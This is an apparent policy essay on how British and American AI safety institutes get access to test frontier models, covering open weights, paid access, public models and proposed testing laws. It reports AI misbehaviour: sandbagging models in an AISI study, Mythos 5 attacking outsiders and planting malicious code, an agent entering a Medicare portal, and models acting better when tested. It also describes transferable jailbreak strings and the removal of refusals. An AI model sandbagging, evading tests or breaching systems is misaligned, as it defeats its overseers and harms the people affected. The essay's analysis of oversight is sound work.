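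CAISI compares models using item response theory, a method from exam research that estimates students' ability and questions' difficulty together. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ−δ)). In its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) put abilities on a scale where every 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solved half the time.

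DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models that were two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had chosen its nine benchmarks before it saw any results, and two of them were not public. It didn't need DeepSeek's cooperation to correct the company's flattering selection of results.

The government's presentation of the first report drew more criticism than the report's methods. In CAISI's press release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford (2025) called the report a political "hit piece". Hartford, who makes AI models without safeguards, pointed out that CAISI had found no spyware or hidden backdoors. He also argued that DeepSeek's app sends data to China but a downloaded model does not, and that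 the report blurred the two.

He was wrong that CAISI had compared DeepSeek with no other open models, since the comparison included OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. His complaint about secret benchmarks is fairer, because secrecy stops developers from training on the questions but also stops outsiders from checking whether the questions are good.

Some headline comparisons also sound worse than the underlying numbers. CAISI announced that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports rates for V3.1 of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for American models.

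Anyone who doubts these figures can download the models and test them. The private evaluation company Vals AI asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of political questions about China. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, described the answer as "complicated". When asked whether China violates human rights, for example, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and described the evidence. CAISI (2025) had found Kimi K2 Thinking heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. This finding fits poorly with the claim in Just Security that CAISI has found Chinese models becoming more ideological with every release, in English as well as Mandarin.

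Despite Lutnick's enthusiasm, CAISI has published results that a government wanting only to advertise American AI would have left out. In 2025 it reported that an American model did similar work for 35% less than DeepSeek's best, but by May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less than the closest American competitor on five of seven benchmarks. It also found that GLM-5.2 resisted all the publicly available hijacking attacks it tried, in which someone hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads.

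### Permission or politics

CAISI is open about Chinese models but silent about American ones, partly because it needs companies' permission to access closed models. Developers may attach conditions to that access.

But those conditions evidently allow some publication. In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI published scores for named American models that it had tested with their outer safeguards off, which ordinary customers cannot do. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. The Kimi K3 report later that month did not name the American models, so Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, could report only that the "top, unnamed US models" averaged 76.2%.

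Politics explains more of what CAISI publishes. Under the White House's AI Action Plan, CAISI is to assess both American and foreign systems, but by CAISI's summary, the instruction to publish evaluations concerns Chinese models. The GLM-5.2 report is dated July 8 and the Kimi K3 report came out on July 23, so the pause on publication that officials ordered in June either did not apply to Chinese models or took effect late.

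Political leaders have also delayed a report on a Chinese model, even though its developer, DeepSeek, could not have blocked publication. The former official writing in Just Security saw CAISI test DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025. The results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders could not decide what to do with them.

OpenAI's gpt-oss helps distinguish between the two explanations. CAISI needed no permission to test it, but used it only as a comparison for the Chinese models in the DeepSeek and Kimi K2 reports. If permission were the only obstacle, CAISI could have evaluated American open-weight models the same way it evaluated Chinese ones.

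Safety is also a reasonable argument for publishing more about Chinese models. When CAISI finds a flaw in a model that OpenAI hosts, OpenAI can fix it for every customer. But nobody can recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so warning users is often the best remedy. Chinese developers also disclose little themselves. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 releases by nine Chinese companies and found published safety results for only 31, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Nine of those 31 releases had results at or before launch.

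On balance, companies' permission determines which American models CAISI can examine and how deeply, while politics has more influence on what the public gets to read. Open weights remove the need for permission but not the political influence. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, has proposed that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese model's release. That deadline would give officials less chance to delay or withhold a result, but very little time to check it.

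### What downloadable weights allow

A tester who keeps a copy of the weights can run the same test on the same model ten years later. If methods have improved by then, the tester can also check whether the old model had an ability that everyone missed. Other researchers can also repeat the work. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, list reproducibility among the practical advantages of open models.

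Researchers who have the weights can also record the numbers that pass between a model's layers and search for patterns that appear when, for instance, the model writes something false.

Researchers can also retrain a model to stop refusing harmful requests, which gives them the kind of helpful-only version that AISI otherwise has to request from a company. CAISI chose to leave GLM-5.2's built-in refusals in place. It therefore warned that its results were a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, since an attacker could remove those refusals.

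Finally, the researchers have no access agreement with the developer, so they don't have to show it a draft or wait for its approval.

AISI relied on these freedoms to study sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues split into two teams. One retrained five models so that some of them underperformed under certain conditions. The other tried to identify which ones by questioning the models, examining their internals and training them further.

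The second team could not reliably identify the sandbaggers. Some had learned to imitate a weaker model convincingly, so questioning them did not help. Only further training consistently brought out a sandbagging model's full ability, and a single correct example was enough. Training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

This complicates AISI's other work, because a tester with a few days of access through an interface would have to rely on the methods that failed. AISI could discover the failure only by building models in which it already knew what was hidden. A company might have allowed such an experiment on a commercial model, but only by letting outsiders train its product to deceive them.

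The joint test of Kimi K3 shows what testers lose without the weights, even when the developer plans to release them. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes Kimi, launched the model on July 16, 2026, and planned to release the weights on July 27. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published their findings four days earlier. They said that the way the model was hosted had limited which hacking tests they could run. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability came from a single 41-task benchmark, so it was less precise than their estimates for other models.

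### The limits of open-weight models

The best open-weight models are behind the best closed ones, though estimates of the gap vary. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months.

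How Kimi models compare with the leading American models depends heavily on the test. Seven weeks after GPT-6 Astra's release, Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored higher than Astra on a general index by the firm Artificial Analysis. In hacking, the older Kimi K3 broke through AISI's simulated network *The Last Ones* in one of ten attempts, three months after Mythos Preview had first done it. On ExploitBench, however, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the strongest American models did so in 20 of 41 tasks on average.

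Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* suggests that the gap may be shrinking on some long hacking tasks. Kimi K3 had some success on a set of these tasks that every publicly evaluated model had failed completely at the end of 2025. But all these estimates compare open models with closed models that are on sale. The gap is wider if the comparison includes models that companies use only internally.

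If open-weight models lag behind closed ones by a few months, the delay is unimportant for research on how to detect sandbagging, but it is a serious problem for a government that wants warning before a dangerous new ability reaches the public. By the time an open-weight model has the ability, customers may have been using it in a closed model for months.

Running the largest models is also expensive. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page lists 2.8 trillion parameters. Storing them at one byte each would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips, one of the types CAISI used for GLM-5.2, and running the model would take more memory. A small institute may be unable to afford to run the model even if it has permission to study it.

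Meinhardt and colleagues note that developers who release a model's weights rarely share its training data too, so researchers often can't trace a strange behavior to its cause in training. A developer can also shape the model before release. Moonshot said it had cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). That may well have been responsible, but outsiders can study only the version Moonshot released.

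The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a joint report with another House committee that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. The sandbagging study gives some support to this worry, although the study is not specific to China.

The supply of new models is also uncertain. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing has not decided how to balance openness against control. Washington could interfere too. A separate Just Security article describes a push by the Trump administration to ban Chinese models and a letter from 179 AI companies opposing the ban. Copies that researchers already have would keep working, but each year without new releases would make them less relevant.

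#### Do the findings apply to closed models?

A study of Kimi, a Chinese model, is a poor guide to how Claude will behave, since even Anthropic's own models can behave very differently from each other. In AISI's simulated hacking challenges, Mythos 5 often tried to attack outsiders and Opus 5.5 never did.

Attack methods transfer better from open models to closed ones, though unevenly. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues used open models to find strings of odd-looking text that made those models answer harmful requests. The same strings also worked on closed models that had not been used to find them, getting past GPT-3.5 in 88% of cases and GPT-4 in 54%, but Claude 2 in only 2%.

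One possible reason is that the open models had learned partly from ChatGPT's answers and so resembled OpenAI's models more than Anthropic's. More recently, Just Security reports, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has said that Moonshot built Kimi K3 partly by training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable 5. If he is right, Kimi K3 might share some weaknesses with Anthropic's models, but researchers would still have to test Anthropic's models to find out.

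### Paying for access like any other customer

Testers can buy access to closed models and examine them without a special agreement. This access isn't enough for every test. For its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI ran its safeguard tests on the public versions of American models, but it needed versions with the outer safeguards off for its ability tests.

Customers must accept the company's terms, which commonly forbid bypassing safeguards, even though testing safeguards requires trying to bypass them. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued that such terms discourage honest safety research, because companies can suspend a researcher's account or threaten legal action. They wanted companies to promise not to sue researchers who follow accepted rules, and to let an independent body decide which researchers qualify for protection, so that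 a company could not use suspensions to punish its critics.

A government whose account was blocked could open another one or complain publicly, but changes to the model are harder to deal with. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked two versions of GPT-4, released three months apart, the same questions about whether numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. The later version may only have responded differently to that type of prompt, so the drop doesn't show that it was less intelligent, but anyone who relied on the earlier result would have been misled.

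Companies now often sell access to dated versions of their models that are supposed to stay fixed. This helps testers until a company withdraws a version or changes the filters around it. A tester who buys access should therefore record the date of every run and repeat a few standard questions throughout the test, because a sharp shift in the answers probably means that the model or its filters have changed.

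Paid access is best for checking a company's published claims about a product already in use. It cannot be used for pre-deployment testing, and it rarely includes the full written reasoning that AISI needed to understand the July incident.

### Should governments train their own models?

A government could study a model without a company's permission if it built the model itself. In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal of Vanderbilt University argue that the United States should develop its own AI capacity instead of relying on a few companies. Their argument is much broader than testing but applies to it too. A public body that trained a model would have the training data, every intermediate version and a full record of the choices made during training, and no company could withdraw access to them.

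The House Homeland Security Committee also wants an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models, so that businesses have something cheap and competitive to use. Such a model would help researchers as much as any other open-weight model, but they would get its training data only if the company that built it chose to publish the data.

A public model isn't the product people use. Suppose AISI had trained a model in 2026 and studied it for a year. It would have known far more about that model than about Mythos 5, but the work would not have revealed that Mythos 5 tries to slip malicious code into strangers' software, or shown a hospital whether the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra work. Answering those questions requires testing the commercial models.

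But a public model could help explain such behaviour. AISI's researchers suspected that Anthropic's training had rewarded Mythos 5 too strongly for finishing tasks, but they could not check. With a public model, they could train two copies that differed only in how strongly the training rewarded success, then compare how often each broke the rules. If the copy with stronger rewards broke them more often, AISI would have direct evidence that this kind of training can cause the problem, and a good question to ask Anthropic. It still would not know whether Anthropic's training had caused the problem in Mythos 5.

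That experiment might need a model nearly as capable as Mythos 5, since a weaker model might never invent false identities. Cost is therefore a strong objection. Epoch AI projected in 2024 that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. One such run would use up more than 12 years of AISI's entire budget, which is roughly $80 million a year.

In *Why 'Open' AI Systems Are Actually Closed* (2024), David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue that even very open systems depend on computing power and other resources that a few large companies control. A government that trained its own model on rented servers would no longer need Anthropic's permission, but it might need Amazon's or Microsoft's cooperation. Public supercomputers reduce this dependence, though they still use chips from a handful of suppliers.

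A government with its own frontier model would also become a developer. Ministers who had spent a billion dollars on it would want good results, and AISI would be testing its own employer's product. This conflict of interest would be at least as bad as the one Britain's partnerships with AI companies create.

Smaller models avoid most of these problems and already provide some of the benefits. In 2025, Swiss public universities released Apertus, which has up to 70 billion parameters, and published its training data and methods along with the weights. AISI has also helped train models for a single experiment. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from AISI and the nonprofit EleutherAI trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters each, about one four-hundredth the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. They removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of some models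 but not others.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this much better than models whose developers had added safeguards only after the main training. They performed just as well on unrelated subjects. But they could still use dangerous information if someone included it in the prompt, so filtering would not stop an attacker who gave the model a search engine.

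No company would have let AISI retrain its main product from scratch without part of its training data, and a paying customer could not have done it either. After this result, governments can ask developers specifically whether they filter their training data in this way. The experiment can't show whether filtering works equally well in a model hundreds of times larger, which might reconstruct the missing knowledge from ordinary textbooks.

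## Legal powers to test: British proposals and the American accord

A government can learn from open-weight models and models of its own, but it still has to ask a company for access to examine its newest closed model before release. A law could require companies to give that access. In autumn 2026 Britain began to write one, while the United States relied on promises.

In October 2025 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered a question about mandatory testing by pointing to AISI's voluntary work with developers. A year later he sounded less content with that arrangement. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on October 12, Narayan (2026) praised AISI's independent testing but warned that the government "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks of AI. He promised to consider how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already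 before Parliament, could better protect essential services.

### The clause in the cyber bill

The bill updates Britain's 2018 cybersecurity regulations for essential services. It adds data centres to those services and applies to firms that provide relevant services in Britain, wherever they are established, according to *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith. The government tabled its AI amendment on October 19, a week after Narayan's statement, Telecompaper reported in *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

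In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical article for the website UnHerd, Smith (2026) writes that the clause would leave the government largely free to decide when to inspect an AI company or test its systems. Officials could also order a developer to run its own tests, and politicians could impose sanctions on a company that did not comply.

A developer would come under the bill through its customers. Smith explains that if an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, the developer could count as a "critical supplier", even if it has no office in Britain. The same could happen if the customer built its system on an open-weight model. The government would find the clause hardest to enforce against a Chinese developer of open-weight models, but it also has the least need to enforce it there, because AISI can download those models.

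This route into the bill may not cover pre-deployment testing, because no power station depends on a model that its developer hasn't released, or on one that only the developer's own staff use. The government might argue that once it has treated OpenAI as a critical supplier because of one model, it can inspect the next one too. The success of that argument depends on whether the duties apply to the company as a whole or only to what it supplies.

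The government has described a narrower purpose than Smith has. According to Telecompaper, the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI cybersecurity incidents occur and keep them from recurring. According to Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, Narayan spoke on October 12 about reporting serious incidents and near misses and making sure someone can review them properly.

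A power like that would resemble an air accident investigator's. It could have helped after an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare portal, an incident that took months to come to light. It would not by itself give AISI access to a model two weeks before launch. Smith and the government could both be right if the wording is broad and today's ministers intend to use it narrowly. A later minister could still use the power to its full extent.

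The government will set much of the detail in secondary legislation after consulting industry. Those rules could specify who carries out inspections, how much notice a developer gets and which versions of a model it must provide. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that mandatory incident reporting will depend on similar choices, including which organisations it covers and what counts as "frontier".

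Smith's main complaint is that the clause would get too little scrutiny. The government introduced it at the last stage for substantive amendments, and she expected the debate on October 26, a week later, to be the only real chance to examine it. The criticism is fair, and the later consultation doesn't fully answer it, because Parliament can normally accept or reject secondary legislation but not amend it.

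The penalties are also uncertain. *The UK's proposed Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, by Whitehead and Gardener, gives the bill's general maximum fine as £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, but it predates the AI clause. If the same ceiling applied to AI developers, a company with a turnover of £20 billion could face a fine of up to £800 million. Britain could easily collect such a fine only from a company with staff, assets or customers in the country.

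Another change to the bill would limit international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes. If that limit covered what inspectors learned about AI models, Britain could tell Canada and France about a flaw but could not tell Japan.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed a clause entitled "AI Security Institute: standards, inspection and enforcement powers", according to a list of Lords amendments published by the UK Parliament. Judging by its title, the clause would have made AISI a regulator, which the government's amendment, as Smith describes it, does not do.

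### What the Commons committee found missing

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, published *Guardrails for growth* on November 18. It found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI and listed ten gaps, including the lack of statutory powers to obtain models and of powers to restrict or halt their deployment. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that in September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, but the committee evidently thought ministers had not secured those powers.

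It lists independent verification of companies' safety claims as a separate gap from access. Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards block 99% of requests for help with biological weapons. With access, AISI could attack the safeguards and measure how often they fail, but a right of access doesn't oblige anyone to check the claim before customers rely on it. An auditor might have a duty to check the claim but only the company's own records to go on.

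The committee also thinks Britain could become a leading exporter of AI assurance. That would give the government a commercial interest in testing, though perhaps a healthier one than its interest in attracting data centres, because nobody would pay for British assurance if it were known to be lenient.

The committee calls AISI's work "invaluable" but points out that the institute is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to models before release nor the disclosure of incidents. It thinks the government, which is accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts, using evidence supplied by AISI.

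The committee also proposes a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. This duty would apply to every model within the law's scope, whereas officials can test only a few in the time available. However, a court might not rule on a breach until after the harm had happened.

Neither measure overcomes the limits of Britain's jurisdiction. The committee concedes that companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. The committee is therefore collecting evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which it hopes Britain can help secure during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

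On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham wrote about AI to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of Commons select committee chairs (Burnham, 2026, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*). The same day, AISI published a letter to him from its two directors (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The prime minister can announce a policy by letter, but the government needs an act of Parliament to oblige developers to hand over models and, under its October plan, the secondary legislation that follows.

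### The American accord

The United States has the jurisdiction that Britain lacks, but it has chosen not to use it in this way. On September 29, 2026, companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The administration uses "super intelligence" as its name for all AI.)

Reuters reported on December 3 that the White House had set deadlines for the accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors should be in place a month before they have a common standard to audit against. Microsoft, which agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, is not among the six.

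The companies made these promises to the administration, and none of the three dated steps involves giving CAISI or AISI a model to test. An auditor may learn a lot about how a company stores its models and who can approve a launch without trying to make a model misbehave.

Since the commitments are voluntary, a company can miss a deadline without breaking the law. But the June export order showed that the administration can still hurt a company's sales. Companies may therefore take the deadlines seriously, though they can't know in advance what penalty a breach would bring, or whether a rival would face the same one.

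It also matters who picks the auditors. Suppose that four auditing firms each have a 60% chance of objecting to a company's safeguards. If the government assigned one at random, the company would face an objection 60% of the time. If the company could sound out all four and hire the most lenient, it would face an objection only if all four objected, or 13% of the time (0.6⁴). But auditors who look at the same evidence tend to agree, so the real difference would be smaller. The government could avoid the problem by assigning the auditors itself, even if the companies still paid them.

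### Third Way's case for compulsory vetting

A few weeks before the accord, the American think tank Third Way argued that voluntary review would not last. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) proposes a law requiring every frontier model to pass an independent review before its release in the United States.

The argument rests partly on the risk that companies will stop cooperating, but its more original part concerns how the government uses its power. Officials showed with the June export order that they can already stop a release, and Sexton objects to how they did it. The order followed another company's tip about a jailbreak, not a systematic evaluation. The government responded very differently to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had similar abilities to Anthropic's Fable 5. When the administration lifted the restrictions, it didn't explain what had made the model safe. A law with published criteria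 would limit officials as well as companies, and customers would know which tests a cleared model had passed.

Sexton compares AI with medicines, nuclear energy and cars, which he says the United States vets before they reach the public. He is right about medicines and reactors, but American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the government tests some of them afterwards and can order recalls. That is still much stricter than the accord, because the standards are law.

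He considers two bodies. CAISI would be the simpler choice, with easier access to classified information, but a government agency can be slow, and the White House could pressure it. The alternative is to license private auditors called Independent Verification Organizations, which appear in the FRONTIER Act, a bill that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development.

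Private auditors would be more independent of the White House, but the companies would pay them, and Sexton worries that they could become "rubber stamps". He also notes that the bill never requires anyone to decide, before a launch, whether to block the model. Auditors must report emergencies but need not give a verdict on ordinary releases.

Either route would need a stronger CAISI. Sexton puts its budget at $15 million, higher than the $10 million in other accounts, and wants it raised to at least $100 million a year, which would exceed AISI's roughly $80 million.

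A power to block releases also needs accurate tests. If 10% of new models were too dangerous to release, and reviewers correctly failed 80% of those but also failed 10% of the safe ones, they would block eight dangerous models and nine safe ones out of every 100. More than half of the models they blocked would be safe. Sexton's proposal allows for such errors by making decisions temporary and reversible where possible, and by letting trusted defenders of critical infrastructure use a model first. The errors are also a reason to start with a power to test, which does less damage when the testers are wrong.

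| | British clause | American accord | Third Way's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Amendment to a bill, with secondary legislation to follow | Voluntary commitments to the administration | Idea for a law |
| Companies | Developers anywhere that supply British essential services | Six companies under the December deadlines | Any developer releasing a frontier model in the United States |
| Main checks | Inspections and tests | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Review before release |
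| If a company breaks the rules or fails | Sanctions | No penalty in law | No release |

### Whether developers would keep models out of Britain

Smith thinks Britain can't risk annoying the companies, because it has no comparable developer of general-purpose models and depends on American and Chinese ones. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, 7% of model releases were late or missing in Britain and 11% in the EU.

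Britain had no law on testing frontier models, so such a law can't explain its 7%, which Smith blames on regulatory friction. If Britain moved to the EU's rate, it would lose or wait for another four releases in every hundred. The harm would be modest if these were ordinary products, but could be serious if they were the most capable models, which a testing law would target.

Withdrawal would also leave Britain with much of the danger. A criminal abroad could still use the model to attack a British hospital, but the hospital could not use it to find its own weaknesses, and AISI would have no right to examine it.

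A developer that left would lose British customers, however, including a government that uses both OpenAI's and Anthropic's products. It would lose far more if Britain and the EU agreed to accept the same tests, because avoiding British testers would then mean giving up the European market as well. The EU already has a right to evaluate models on its market, so Britain would have an existing system to join. The objection hardly applies to Sexton's proposal, since few American developers could afford to leave the United States.

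British law would be weakest when the American government opposes access. If an American export order forbids a company to share a model, the company will almost certainly obey it and risk the British fine. The law could help more against an informal request. When the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to keep models from AISI, neither had a legal duty to Britain to cite in refusing. A British law would have created one, though a company that feared the administration might still have complied.

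### Whether compelled companies would help less

Companies that cooperate voluntarily have given AISI much more than basic access to their models, but a company acting under an order might provide only the model and a short manual, and deal with AISI through a lawyer.

How much this matters depends on how complete voluntary access is. Suppose developers voluntarily show AISI 80% of the models with a certain flaw, and with their willing help it finds the flaw in 60% of those. It then catches 48% of all the flawed models. AISI would catch more if a law gave it every model, as long as the loss of goodwill did not push its success rate below 48%. If developers had been showing it only half of the flawed models, it would have caught 30%, and the law would be an improvement unless the success rate fell below 30%.

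So the objection is strong for a company that already shares nearly everything and weak for one that withholds the models it is worried about. But AISI can't easily tell which kind it is dealing with.

Companies that cooperate voluntarily don't always offer much beyond what they are asked for, either. In the 2020 election studies, Meta's researchers had a reputation for answering precise questions truthfully and offering little else. A law could explicitly require the most important kinds of help, such as access to an existing version without safeguards, the model's full reasoning, a minimum number of testing days and a technical contact who has to answer questions. Companies could still offer more, and would have reason to, because AISI finds flaws they want to fix.

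A vague law would be worse than either arrangement. If it required only "reasonable access", a company could spend the three weeks before a launch disputing what that means.

### Separating AISI from the regulator

Companies now tell AISI about weaknesses partly because it can't punish them. If the same staff could fine a developer or stop its product, the developer's lawyers would want to read every message first. The public might also trust AISI less, because if it had approved a model, it would have a reason to play down a later flaw that suggested the approval was a mistake.

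The usual answer is to put testing and enforcement in different organisations. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch can demand evidence after a crash but can't fine an airline, and its reports do not assign blame. The Civil Aviation Authority regulates airlines. AISI could likewise have a legal right of access to models, while a separate regulator dealt with companies that refused it. This arrangement fits the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's view of AISI better than Lord Clement-Jones's clause, which would have combined inspection and enforcement.

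Separating AISI from the regulator would not fully reassure the companies. A developer will treat AISI's testers as the regulator's inspectors if AISI passes on every result. But if AISI passes on nothing, the regulator may not hear about a dangerous model until the public does. A workable rule would require AISI to report specific findings, such as a model's ability to break into a hardened network on its own, and let it handle lesser flaws privately with the developer. Companies would dislike some of those disclosures, but they would know before the test began which kinds of findings AISI had to report.

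One argument for combining the roles is that a single body could act on a finding the same afternoon, without having to persuade another agency that the test was sound. That speed could be valuable when tests finish only four days before a launch, as AISI's did for GPT-6.2 Astra. Two separate bodies could achieve most of that speed with an emergency procedure.

### What a law could change

A law could remove some of the dependence on companies almost entirely and would barely affect other parts of it.

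| Problem | What a good law could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| A developer refuses or withdraws access | Penalise refusal | The developer could leave the market or accept the fine |
| A developer shows only some models or versions | Require a list of models and access to the final version | Testers might not know that the list was incomplete |
| Testing time is too short | Set a minimum period | Some flaws take longer to find |
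| A company can block publication | Limit its objections to errors and secrets | Testers might still soften their reports |
| Another government forbids access | Give companies a reason to refuse informal requests | A formal order would still prevail |
| Officials want good relations with companies | Remove the fear of losing access | Investment, public contracts and future jobs |

Models that companies use only internally would be the hardest to cover. Sexton wants oversight throughout development, and the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary act during development. An American law could cover these models because most of the companies train them under American jurisdiction. A British law could cover Google DeepMind's work in London, but it would give Britain little power over a model kept on servers in California.

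A legal right to test a model also can't stop it from behaving better when it recognises that it is being tested. AISI would face that problem with GPT-6 Astra whether OpenAI provided the model voluntarily or under an order.

Legal power over companies would also not oblige a government to publish what it found. CAISI stopped publishing because officials told it to, and Sexton's requirement that evaluations be as transparent "as practicable" would let the same officials decide what was practicable. A stricter law could set a deadline for publishing each result and allow an exception only if a minister, or the commerce secretary in the US, gave the legislature a written reason.
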